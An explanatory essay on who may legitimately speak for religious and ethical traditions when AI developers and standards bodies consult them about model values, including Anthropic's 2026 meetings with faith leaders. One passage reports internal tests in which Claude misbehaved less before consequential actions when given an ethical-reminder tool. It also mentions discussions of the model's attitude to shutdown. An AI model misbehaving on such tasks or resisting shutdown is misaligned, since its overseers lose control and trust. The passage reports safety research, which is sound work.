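# Who speaks for an ethical or religious tradition when values are set for AI

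## What it means to speak for a tradition

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of the bodies that write technical standards, now ask clergy, theologians and philosophers how those systems should behave. Fauria (2026) reported in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such meetings are useful to a company only if the participants can tell it something about the far larger number of people in their groups who did not attend.

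A tradition is a continuing body of religious or philosophical teaching and practice whose members argue about what it requires, so nobody can learn its position from a single text or person. Many people and bodies, called claimants here, say they speak for a tradition or are treated as if they do. An interlocutor is a claimant whom a developer or standards body has chosen to consult. The choice of interlocutors determines much of what the developer will hear.

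### Standing for others and acting for them

Most theory of representation comes from political thinkers who had parliaments in mind. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point. Pitkin defined representing as making present again and distinguished two broad ways of doing it, which Saward (2006) lays out in *The Representative Claim*. A person or thing stands for a group by resembling it or by serving as its symbol, which requires no action, so even a flag can do it. Acting for a group means doing something on its behalf, in its interest and in a way that responds to its wishes. A Sikh engineer on a company's advisory panel stands for Sikhs by resembling them, while a conference of bishops that negotiates with a government over school funding acts for Catholics.

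According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation*, we judge resemblance by its accuracy, a symbol by whether the group accepts it, and someone who acts for a group by whether the results serve the group. A panel with one member from each of eight faiths could therefore do well on resemblance even if none of the eight had ever acted for anyone. Pitkin distrusted resemblance because a group can hold people accountable for their actions but hardly for their characteristics.

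Acting for others usually involves two safeguards. Authorisation gives someone the right to speak for a group, for example through an election, an appointment or a lottery. Accountability lets the group question, correct or remove that person afterwards. Either can exist without the other. A synod may appoint a bishop it has no power to dismiss, and a preacher nobody appointed may quickly lose his followers if he says something they reject.

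Accountability also comes in weaker and stronger forms. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes having to explain oneself from being open to punishment. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane add that the judgement of peers and fear for their reputation also restrain unelected actors. These softer restraints matter a good deal in religion, where many respected teachers hold no office they could lose.

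### An imam in the newspaper

Suppose a local reporter is writing about chatbots that answer religious questions. She calls the imam of the nearest mosque, who says he would not trust one. The next morning, her paper runs the story under the headline "Muslims wary of AI", presenting one imam's opinion as the view of Muslims in general.

The mosque's committee hired this man to lead prayers and teach children. The town's Muslims, many of whom attend another mosque or none, never authorised him to speak for them, and he is not accountable to them. Those who disagree with him can write to the editor, but they cannot make him explain himself. The committee could dismiss him as imam, but it could not stop the newspaper from using him as its Muslim voice. Even if he meant to give only his own opinion, readers come away thinking they know what Muslims believe.

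The political theorist Michael Saward's account of representation helps to show how this happens. He holds that representation is a claim which others may accept or reject, and that elections are only one setting for it. A representative claim has five parts. A *maker* presents a *subject* as standing for an *object*, which is a picture of some real *referent*, and offers this claim to an *audience*. In the example, the newspaper is the maker, the imam is the subject, and the readers are the audience. The object is "Muslims", pictured as a body of people with one wary opinion, and the referent is the several thousand actual Muslims of the town. The maker and subject can be the same person, as when a politician says "I represent you", or different people, as in Saward's example of someone who tells Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries.

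The most useful part of this for anyone planning a consultation is the distinction between the object, which is a picture of a group, and the referent, which is the group itself. The picture is always selective, and Saward compares it to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt. The people in the picture can dispute it, which Saward calls "reading back". The picture may also silence them, because an audience that believes it has heard from a group has less reason to listen to its members. A developer that announces it has taken in "the Buddhist perspective" is therefore making a claim of its own as well as receiving one.

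Saward sets aside, at least at first, the question of which claims deserve acceptance. His account is therefore incomplete for cases like the imam's, where most of the people who accept the claim are outsiders. Their acceptance gives the imam influence, but it is not evidence that the town's Muslims would agree.

### Spokespeople whom the group never chose

In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on public matters, although no systematic procedure elected or selected that person. The audience's treatment is enough to create the role. The audience can attribute the person's words to the group, regard the person as a credible source on the group, rely on their testimony to learn what the group wants, or invite them to stand in for it. The newspaper did the first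 of these, and a company that holds a consultation will often do all four.

The role of spokesperson depends on the audience and setting, so an imam can be "the Muslim voice" for one newspaper but have no such role at a nearby mosque. People can also have the role without wanting it or knowing that they have it. Salkin calls these people conscripted.

Informal representatives acquire the power to influence what an audience believes about a group and its values. Salkin does not regard this as bad in itself. Informal representatives often voice interests that elected politicians ignore, and some groups have no other advocate. But the group has little recourse when a representative gets it wrong. Salkin recalls that Benjamin Netanyahu, then as now Israel's prime minister, presented himself in 2015 as an emissary of the entire Jewish people when he condemned the coming nuclear agreement with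 Iran. The essayist David Harris Gershon objected that 52 percent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. Netanyahu claimed to speak for American Jews too, but unlike Israeli voters, they could not remove him from office.

Authorisation still matters on Salkin's account, because only a representative whom the group has authorised can make concessions on its behalf. This limits what AI developers can get from most consultations. A theologian whom no church has sent can inform a company about Christian thought, but she cannot agree on behalf of Christians that a model's behaviour is acceptable.

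Salkin also gives the audience duties. Before treating someone as a group's voice, the audience should have reason to believe that the person knows enough and is willing, and that the group has given its authorisation or would give it. The audience must also have answered any standing presumption against treating the person this way. Salkin grants that these conditions are hard to meet. The words "or would give it" are the weak point in practice, because an organisation that wants to finish its consultation can easily persuade itself that the absent members would have agreed.

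Some official consultations have treated people as representatives of groups that did not choose them. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, discuss a United Nations programme to reduce emissions from deforestation, whose rules require the participation of Indigenous peoples and local communities. In Uganda, the organisations that ran the consultation divided the population into "communities" of farmers, bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited representatives who had no mandate from any of them. In Nigeria, organisers picked villagers who seemed typical. Townsend and Lupin also cite interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia, including one whom the study calls Jay. He kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves, but they continued to treat his opinions as the Indigenous view.

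Townsend and Lupin distinguish speaking *as* a member of a group from speaking *for* it. Someone who speaks as a member offers a perspective from inside the group, while someone who speaks for the group commits its members to answer for what was said. The villagers could have spoken as members, but the organisers recorded them as speaking for their communities, and the communities lost their say. AI developers who make the same mistake may do a smaller wrong, because they mostly consult by choice, whereas these organisers had an obligation to the communities. A company can easily avoid the mistake by reporting what a Hindu philosopher said as that philosopher's view rather than as the Hindu view.

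### Whether to speak for others at all

One response to these dangers is to let people speak only for themselves. The philosopher Linda Alcoff considered it in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), which grew out of an argument among feminists, some of whom thought it arrogant and illegitimate to speak even for other women. *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the essay, traces the worry to two claims. The first is that a speaker's social position, which she cannot step outside, affects what her words mean and whether they deserve belief. The second is that privileged people speaking for less privileged ones have in many cases made the oppression worse.

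Alcoff accepts both claims but does not conclude that people should stop speaking for others. A rule that people may speak only for their own group requires someone to decide where the group ends, which is often what is in dispute. A rule that people may speak only for themselves can become an excuse for ignoring injustice or a way to avoid criticism. Some people are also not in a position to speak for themselves. Alcoff asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, be open about how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and consider the likely effects of their words.

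A similar inequality to the one that worried Alcoff exists within religious traditions. People invited to meetings at technology companies tend to have degrees, good English and an institution behind them. A village priest or a grandmother who runs the household shrine has none of these, and may well know more about what it is like to live in the tradition. Alcoff's last point, about effects, applies to the company as well as its guests, since a remark made at a meeting can end up shaping answers to millions of users.

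### Where values enter an AI system

People who speak for a tradition can influence an AI model's behaviour at four main points. The most visible is the model constitution or specification, a developer's written statement of the values and behaviour it wants a model to have, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The second is human feedback. Developers or their contractors pay annotators to write examples or compare possible answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers the annotators prefer. The third is evaluations, which test a model's behaviour. Whoever writes a test about end-of-life care, for example, has to decide what counts as a good answer. The fourth is technical standards. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization set out processes that developers may adopt or a regulator may require.

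Representation differs at each point. Drafters of a constitution can invite named scholars and argue with them. Standards bodies have members and voting rules, which brings them closer to formal representation. Annotators usually work as anonymous individuals. If a developer takes the ratings of forty annotators in Indonesia as the judgement of Indonesian Muslims, it makes those annotators representatives without their knowledge.

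### Is "religion" the right thing to represent?

All of this assumes that traditions have clear boundaries and can be consulted in turn, which many scholars of religion doubt. The historian of religion Jonathan Z. Smith wrote in 1982 that people have imagined gods throughout history, but that Western people have had "only the last few centuries in which to imagine religion". He meant religion as a general category that includes Christianity, Buddhism and others. European Christians increasingly used that category as their empires met unfamiliar cultures and tried to classify them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Concept of Religion*. Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, told Fauria that the people who practised what we call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived.

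The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that the common picture of a religion as a rule book comes from scriptural religion, which in practice means the Abrahamic faiths of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. An AI developer that asks each faith for its moral principles will get a ready answer from those that usually codify them, but traditions that centre on ritual, ancestors or a relationship with a teacher will first have to translate themselves into principles, and much may be lost. Averaging the answers makes the problem worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view, but an average requires comparable units, and Keane's point is that the traditions do not provide them.

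Some scholars have concluded from Smith that religion does not exist apart from the concept, as Schilbrack (2017) notes in *A realist social ontology of religion*. ORELA's *Should We Give Up Speaking about Religion?* (2022) treats that as a misreading of him. The weaker conclusion, that a category can have a colonial origin and still have members today, seems right. Hundreds of millions of people now call themselves Hindus and hold weddings and funerals under that name, so a dispute about nineteenth-century scholarship would be a poor reason for a company to leave them out.

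Developers also cannot wait for the dispute to end, because users already ask chatbots questions such as how to arrange a Hindu father's funeral, and the models answer. If a company has consulted nobody, its model's answer will reflect the training text and the annotators' preferences. The political theorist Iris Young, whom Salkin quotes, argued that representation remains necessary even though nobody can find a single interest that all members of a group share.

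The criticism does change how interviewers should ask about a tradition. "What does Hinduism teach about death?" invites one person to describe the whole tradition. A better interviewer would ask a priest from Varanasi and a nurse from Leicester what their own families do when someone dies, who among the people they know would do it differently, and whether the question makes sense to them. Their answers would cover lived religion, meaning what adherents do and believe in daily life, as well as official teaching. They could also reply that the matter is more one of ritual or kinship than of ethics, or that the company has drawn the group's boundary in the wrong place. But their answers would be particular and partly conflicting, and so much harder to turn into a line of a model specification than a list of principles.

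## What AI developers and standards bodies have asked of religious thinkers

AI developers consult religious thinkers for at least three purposes, sometimes all in one meeting. They may want evidence of what a tradition holds, practical wisdom about a problem the tradition has long experience with, or consent to what they are doing. Each purpose calls for different people, so a developer that has not chosen a purpose cannot tell whether it has invited the right ones. The purpose also determines whether the developer can use conflicting answers, such as those from a priest and a nurse.

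### Three purposes of consultation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a Jain may swallow a capsule made of gelatine, which comes from animals. A good answer needs evidence of what Jain texts and teachers say, where they disagree, and what Jains do when a doctor prescribes such a capsule. The developer therefore needs people who know the whole range of Jain opinion, including the views they reject. A historian who is not a Jain may describe that range better than a devout Jain who knows only her own family's custom. For an accurate description, the developer should ask several independent people and compare their answers with texts and surveys.

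Practical wisdom comes from a different sort of person. A chaplain who has worked in a hospice for twenty years knows a good deal about what to say to a dying man's daughter, and a monk who trains novices has seen how people acquire patience and lose it. It hardly matters whether the chaplain is typical of her church or whether her bishop would endorse her advice, because the developer can try the advice and see whether the model behaves better.

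Consent is much harder to obtain. Only people the group has authorised can give it, and they must be free to refuse. Few traditions have anyone who could consent for all their adherents. Companies can more easily gain legitimacy with outsiders, such as regulators, customers and journalists, who may trust a company more because religious figures took part. For this, the participants need only be well known or respectable.

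A company can misrepresent a religious tradition when it uses advice it gathered for one purpose to serve another. If it consults a Methodist chaplain about grief and then cites her advice in a press release as proof that it "worked with the Methodists", it presents her as a spokeswoman for millions of people who never heard of the consultation.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic's consultations are the best documented case. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's research into what happens inside its models, began approaching religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025, according to *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times investigation by Elizabeth Dias republished in The Salt Lake Tribune. Private meetings and calls with dozens of scholars from around the world followed.

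The first large meeting that participants have described took place at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 30 and 31 March 2026. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who directs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, recalls in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens* that he sat in a board room with fourteen other Christian scholars and at least four Anthropic employees. A Washington Post report republished by Beliefnet (2026) describes the guests more broadly, as about 15 Christian leaders from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. They discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should take to being shut off, and whether it could be a "child of God".

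Not all of these topics need the same guests. A parish priest who has sat with many bereaved families can help with grief even if other priests would handle it differently. Whether a machine could be a child of God is a question of Christian doctrine, and a company that wants to know what Christians believe about it needs more than the opinions of 15 people. In *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in*, written for the Catholic outlet Aleteia, Bryan (2026) welcomed the meeting but insisted that Claude is an artefact with no soul and no capacity for genuine virtue in the Christian sense.

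A wider group met at Anthropic for two days in April. *The Coming Flood* (Kadous, 2026), a Muslim participant's account, lists Buddhists, Jews, Muslims, Catholics, Protestants, Hindus and some people who fitted no single tradition. Anthropic had also invited investors, including the Baha'i venture capitalist Jenna Nicholas, who wrote about the meeting in *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (Religion News Service).

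The date of this meeting is slightly uncertain. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* puts a multi-faith meeting in late April, but Kadous published his account on 23 April. The article may refer to a different event, since the faiths it lists closely match those at a roundtable called the "Faith-AI Covenant". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an interfaith organisation held that roundtable in New York at about that time, and Anthropic and OpenAI attended.

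On 19 May Anthropic published its own account, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), which is the source of the figure of more than 15 groups. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), a version of Fauria's article, points out that the account does not list them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the groups include both Sunni and Shia Muslims, or whether several are Protestant denominations. The figure also does not show how many people came from each group or what standing they had in it.

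### Who came, and how the company found them

Anthropic seems to have found at least some of its guests through personal networks. Cootsona received an email. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told Scientific American that his invitation came through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. Social scientists use this method, called snowball sampling, to reach people who are hard to find, but people tend to recommend others like themselves.

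The participants whose names are public tend to have worked in technology or studied it. Green is a Catholic academic who works on technology. Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest with a parish in Silicon Valley, was a technology executive before his ordination. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi from Israel, is a former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. Meghan Sullivan is a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who runs an initiative on ethics and AI. DZ Kalman, who attended in April, is a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet. In the center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), he hopes that Silicon Valley will stop treating religious wisdom as "niche and divisive".

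Most of these people do not lead their traditions, although some lead congregations or organisations. The clearest exception is an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who belongs to one of that church's highest governing bodies. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that Anthropic also consulted this apostle, and *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that it has consulted a Hindu monk.

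This was a sensible way to choose people to advise on forming a model's character. A priest who understands how engineers work can get to the useful part of a conversation quickly, and Anthropic had only two days with each large group. But the same people are a poor sample for learning what Catholics or Jews believe, since very few Catholics or Jews have worked in technology or published on machine ethics. People who think the technology should not exist may also have been less likely to be invited or to accept.

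Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, according to the Salt Lake Tribune. Cootsona and Kadous both wrote under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it. A company has ordinary reasons to protect unpublished work, and a rabbi may speak more freely if his congregation will not read his words in the newspaper. But the rule also makes speakers less accountable. If a Buddhist teacher told Anthropic something that most Buddhists would dispute, other Buddhists could not find out who said it, and they could correct it only if someone else reported it.

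### What Anthropic wanted and what came of it

Anthropic says it was mainly seeking practical wisdom, or "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms", and that it does not mean to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. It hoped the conversations would inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains into the model and the behaviours it chooses to evaluate. Green understood the aim similarly. The company cannot write a rule for every case Claude will meet, so it wants to give the model a disposition to behave well, and religions have long experience of trying to do that with people.

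The company writes that it also hoped to share what it knows about frontier AI and its risks with its guests. According to the New York Times investigation, one of the discussions' two purposes was to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Many of the 20 thinkers whom Dias interviewed had arrived sceptical and left ready to take the idea seriously. Kadous recalls that attendees received cloth-bound copies of Claude's constitution and of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that staff asked them to tell others what they had seen. Participants who learn about AI from the company before advising it are less independent advisers on questions such as whether Claude can suffer. This is hard to avoid, because useful advice requires some knowledge of the technology, but a company could also let its guests hear from critics.

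One result of the conversations is public. In a session with scholars who work on neuroscience and character formation, the group kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A person under pressure to act against her values can turn to a mentor or sponsor as an external conscience. To see whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several of the company's internal tests.

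Anthropic gave no figures, and it did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. One check would be to have the tool return a neutral sentence and see whether the model improves as much. But the experiment shows how practical wisdom can work in a consultation. The researchers could test the scholars' suggestion directly, so they did not have to decide whether the scholars spoke for anyone. The result also has little to do with any particular tradition. The idea of a mentor as an external conscience would be familiar in a monastery, a Sufi order or Alcoholics Anonymous, and the scholars in that session may not have been religious at all.

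Other advice is not suited to such a test. Cootsona reports that Anthropic's staff described an earlier discussion about users in despair. A Catholic had suggested that Claude could remind such a person that she is a child of God, made in God's image, and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had said that the problem was attachment and that we have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both perspectives, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

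He was right to wonder, since one adviser's answer depends on the existence of a soul, which the other adviser denies. A model could still learn something from both, such as how to stay with someone who feels worthless without arguing with her. It could also draw on Catholic or Buddhist teaching when a user has said that she belongs to that tradition. Anthropic would then need evidence of how Catholics and Buddhists actually talk to people in despair, and one adviser from each tradition is not enough. Blending the two teachings into a single message for everybody would probably produce something that neither adviser would recognise.

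The effect on the constitution is harder to trace. Bryan reports that McGuire had contributed to revisions before the March meeting. Kadous received the document in April and found it Western and focused on the individual, with little about community or faith. It had no equivalent of *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that people become persons through other people, or of the *ummah*, the worldwide community of Muslims. He also thought it missed what religions have learned about turning moral character into practice. Kadous left open whether Anthropic would respond, and Green recalls that the participants in his meeting also wondered what to do with all the information. A company could answer both questions by publishing the main criticisms it received, along with what it changed or why it changed nothing.

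### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethical talk or respected advisers to improve its reputation while carrying on as before. Green described such a suspicion among some of the Christians at the March meeting, telling the Washington Post that they at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was then in a dispute with the United States government, which had stopped federal agencies from using its models after the company tried to limit their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

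The participants who have spoken publicly mostly reject the charge. All four who talked to the Post thought Anthropic's people truly wanted outside help. Sullivan, who had talked to other technology companies, found Anthropic's engagement with religion more rigorous and compared its culture to that of a good college campus. Green told Scientific American that the effort was sincere as far as he could tell, and that religious thinkers would soon notice a pretence and Anthropic would find it hard to recover from the backlash. Kadous was not paid to attend, apart from parking, meals and a few small gifts such as a mug. He believed the people he met were sincere but said he could not vouch for the whole company.

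This testimony deserves some weight because the witnesses come from different traditions and several arrived with doubts. But they had all accepted an invitation and enjoyed good access to a powerful company, and some hoped for more access. Cootsona, for example, wrote that he hoped to stay near the rooms where decisions are made. Their testimony also concerns the researchers they met, who may be sincere and still lose an argument with colleagues about a product launch.

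Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, suggested to Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge AI companies by what they do than by whether they are sincere, and to keep in mind the incentives their business model creates. She also worries that religious language in Silicon Valley can encourage a tribal mentality and give leaders more power to inspire obedience.

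Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah largely agrees with her about incentives. Speaking at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI, Olah said that every leading AI laboratory works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for critics outside those pressures who would tell the laboratories when they fail (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*).

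The record of conduct so far is mixed. The reminder tool is evidence against the charge of ethics washing, since Anthropic took an idea from a consultation, built it and measured the result. But the company spent little on the tool, and it made the model better behaved, which is also good for business. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the company did something expensive because its advisers asked for it, such as delaying a product or giving up a profitable use. No public account of the meetings describes such a case.

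Some critics object to what the meetings left out. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the turn to religion is a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that people in such conversations take it as given that these systems will be built and discuss only how to make them good. Alex Pascal, a former adviser to President Biden, said in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) that he hoped faith leaders were telling companies that so few people should not hold the power to design AI.

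These objections matter most if anyone treats the meetings as consent to Anthropic building Claude. People can discuss how Claude should comfort the bereaved without agreeing that Anthropic should build it, and Anthropic does not claim that the participants have agreed to that.

A company can gain legitimacy without any such claim, however. Green joined several Catholic scholars in a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What is Anthropic*. In October 2026 Catholic theologians urged a federal appeals court to rehear the company's case and argued that its position conforms with Catholic teaching, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. Catholics have their own reasons to oppose autonomous weapons, and nothing suggests that Anthropic held its meetings to recruit supporters. Still, Green is both a leading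 witness to the company's sincerity and its ally in a lawsuit, and both facts matter in weighing what he says.

### Standards bodies and UNESCO

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, had committees of volunteers write a long guidance document called *Ethically Aligned Design*. It released drafts in 2016 and 2017 and a full edition in 2019. After readers complained that the first draft was too Western, the IEEE broadened its membership and added a chapter on "classical ethics". That chapter criticises the monopoly of Western traditions and discusses how Buddhist, *ubuntu* and Shinto ideas might apply to the design of AI.

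The information ethicist Jared Bielby chaired the committee responsible for the chapter. Its members took part as individuals with relevant knowledge, and no Buddhist order or Shinto shrine association had to approve the text. This arrangement suits a chapter meant to show engineers ideas they may not know, but it would not support the claim that Buddhists accept the design principles in the rest of the document.

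IEEE 7000, a standard from 2021, leaves more of the work to the companies that adopt it. It sets out a process for project teams to identify the values that a new system may affect. The team considers the system using several ethical theories, including duty ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences. The standard also encourages teams to draw on ethical traditions from the place where people will use the system. A team building a tutoring app for Indonesia might therefore turn to Islamic ethics and need someone to explain it. The cheapest choice would be a local engineer who happens to be Muslim, but that engineer would give the team only one Muslim's view.

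UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, needed governments to agree to its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. In 2020 its director-general appointed 24 experts from different regions to write a draft, and UNESCO then invited public comment on it. Governments negotiated the final text, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. This is the clearest case of consent among the three, but the consent came from states. Religious believers could comment on the draft, but otherwise had to rely on their governments to speak for them, which the Baha'is of Iran could hardly do because the Iranian state persecutes them.

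## How authority is arranged in different traditions

A developer that wants evidence of what a tradition teaches has to find out whose answers its adherents consider binding, or at least give weight to. In a centralised tradition, one office can settle a question for everybody, while in a decentralised one, several authorities can answer the same question and none can overrule the others. Most traditions fall in between, and even the Catholic Church, which outsiders often take as the model of a centralised religion, leaves many questions unsettled.

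### Traditions with a governing office

The Catholic Church calls its teaching authority the magisterium. The pope and the bishops in communion with him exercise it at several levels, and a Vatican instruction on the work of theologians (Vatican, 1990) sets out the assent each requires. Catholics must believe, as a matter of faith, whatever the Church solemnly declares that God has revealed. They must firmly accept truths that the Church teaches definitively because of their close connection with revelation. Teaching that the pope or bishops do not intend as definitive calls for a "religious submission of will and intellect". Church leaders also sometimes intervene in current disputes that involve both firm principles and uncertain facts, and the Vatican concedes that some such documents may have deficiencies.

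The Catholic Church's answer to a new question often starts in a Vatican department, whose staff draft a text and take it to the pope. If he expressly approves it, the text shares in his ordinary teaching authority. Theologians are supposed to judge its weight by the kind of document it is, how insistently the Church has repeated the teaching, and the wording.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has fewer levels. Its president and his counsellors form the First Presidency, and the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles ranks below them. Church scripture requires each body to decide unanimously, so one dissenting apostle can hold up a decision. The leaders announce decisions in letters to congregations or add them to the General Handbook, which local leaders follow worldwide. One apostle's speech or book does not have this standing. The apostle whom Anthropic consulted could explain his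 church's teaching with great authority, but he could not extend it to a new question by himself.

### Traditions in which several authorities answer

Most Shia Muslims are Twelvers. A Twelver without advanced legal training chooses a senior jurist, known as a *marja* or source of emulation, and follows his rulings. A jurist usually reaches this rank after decades of teaching in a seminary city such as Najaf in Iraq or Qom in Iran. Other scholars come to regard him as one of the most learned, and believers begin to send him questions and religious taxes. He publishes a manual of rulings, and his office answers questions that the manual does not cover. His rulings bind his own followers but not those of another marja, so two Twelvers can be bound by different answers to the same question.

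A Sunni Muslim who is unsure what her religion requires can describe her situation to a mufti, who looks for a rule in the works of his school of law or, if the problem is new, reasons from the Quran, reports about the Prophet and earlier rulings. Most muftis work within one of four schools, though the Amman Message, a declaration that Muslim scholars endorsed in 2005, recognises eight across all of Islam. The mufti's fatwa is an opinion, and she may ask another mufti if it does not persuade her. Councils of jurists also issue joint fatwas on new medical and financial questions, and Islamic banks hire their own panels, called Shariah boards. A joint fatwa usually carries more weight than a single mufti's, but muftis outside the council may still disagree.

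The Eastern Orthodox churches share their doctrine and worship, but each of the fourteen or so self-governing churches has its own synod of bishops. The Patriarch of Constantinople ranks first in honour but cannot give the other churches orders. When he convened a council in Crete in 2016, after decades of preparation, four churches stayed away, including the Russian church, which is the largest. A consultant who has the Patriarch's answer therefore still has to ask the Russian church for its own.

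In Orthodox Judaism, a person with a hard question asks a rabbi, who may pass it to a decisor, an expert who rules on Jewish law. The decisor replies with a reasoned opinion based on the Talmud and later codes, and the opinion gains authority as other rabbis cite it. Conservative Judaism also regards Jewish law as binding but allows it to change more. Its North American law committee has 25 voting rabbis, and an opinion needs only six votes to become a recognised position. The committee can therefore approve contradictory opinions, as it did in 2006 on same-sex relationships, and the local rabbi chooses between them. Reform rabbis publish opinions on Jewish law as guidance and leave the decision to the individual.

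Hindu and Buddhist authority mostly passes down lineages of teachers and pupils. A Hindu may follow a guru, a family priest or the head of a monastery, whose rulings count mainly within that lineage. The Shankaracharyas, who head monasteries that claim the philosopher Shankara as their founder, are among the most senior figures in Hinduism. Yet when they declined to attend the consecration of the Ram temple at Ayodhya in January 2024, the ceremony went ahead and millions of Hindus celebrated. Lay Buddhists generally take advice from a particular teacher or temple. The Dalai Lama, whom outsiders sometimes treat as a Buddhist pope, has no authority over Buddhists in Thailand or Japan and is not the formal head of his own school.

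### Two Vatican documents on AI

The Catholic Church has issued two long official texts on AI since the start of 2025. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note of 117 numbered paragraphs that Pope Francis approved. A developer can find answers in it within an hour. *Antiqua et Nova* states that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, that only a human being can be morally responsible, that no machine should ever choose to kill a person, and that anyone who puts an AI in the place of God commits idolatry.

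These answers do not all have the same standing. The ban on idolatry comes from scripture, whereas the claim that AI cannot replicate moral discernment is partly a judgement about technology, which the drafters qualified with the word "currently". If a model's output describes both simply as "what the Catholic Church teaches", it omits a distinction that Catholics make. According to *AI and the Vatican*, the note's drafters were not trying to correct errors, unlike those of most notes the doctrinal department has issued in recent decades.

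Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in person on 25 May 2026. It carries more weight because it is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from the pope, though he did not issue it *ex cathedra*, the rare form in which a pope defines a doctrine infallibly. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who sat on the launch panel, writes in *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026) that Catholic theologians include optimists about AI, more guarded thinkers and some "radical pessimists". She thinks Leo drew on all of them and stayed closest to a prudent middle position. Her account of the disagreement is more credible because her role in the launch gave her reason to stress agreement.

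One of the sharpest disputes so far concerns war. Catholics have traditionally judged wars by conditions such as a just cause, last resort and the protection of civilians. Leo wrote that this "just war" theory is "now outdated", though he kept the right to self-defence in the strictest sense. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* (2026), an essay from a Catholic publisher, objects that he cited only Pope Francis in support and that he relies on several of the conditions elsewhere in the encyclical. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, still lists the conditions. Leo himself told reporters on 6 June that in Iran "the criteria for a just war are not present".

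Other Catholics welcomed the change. Steven Greydanus, a deacon in the Archdiocese of Newark, called it a "bold step forward" that could lead to a revision of the Catechism, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic leaders weigh pope's AI encyclical, say it will take time* (2026). If a Catholic soldier asks a chatbot whether he may fight, an answer based on only the encyclical or only the Catechism would mislead him.

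Catholics even disagree about how to voice their disagreements with Church teaching. In 1990 the Vatican told theologians to take their difficulties to church authorities and avoid the mass media. Word on Fire, which published its criticism on the open web, maintains that Catholics with concerns have an obligation to express them. Holquin (2026), in *Receiving Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that the way the faithful receive a papal text is part of how the Church teaches. If he is right, an encyclical's meaning for Catholics may take years to settle, and a developer that quotes it in the first month is leaving out the response of the faithful.

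### Why the easiest tradition to consult gets the most weight

Traditions with a central governing office are easier to consult. The Vatican has a published text, official translations and an office to contact. Someone who wants the Sunni view has to choose among many muftis and defend the choice, and Confucianism has no clergy to contact. Because consultants work to deadlines, traditions with a governing office are likely to get more than their share of attention.

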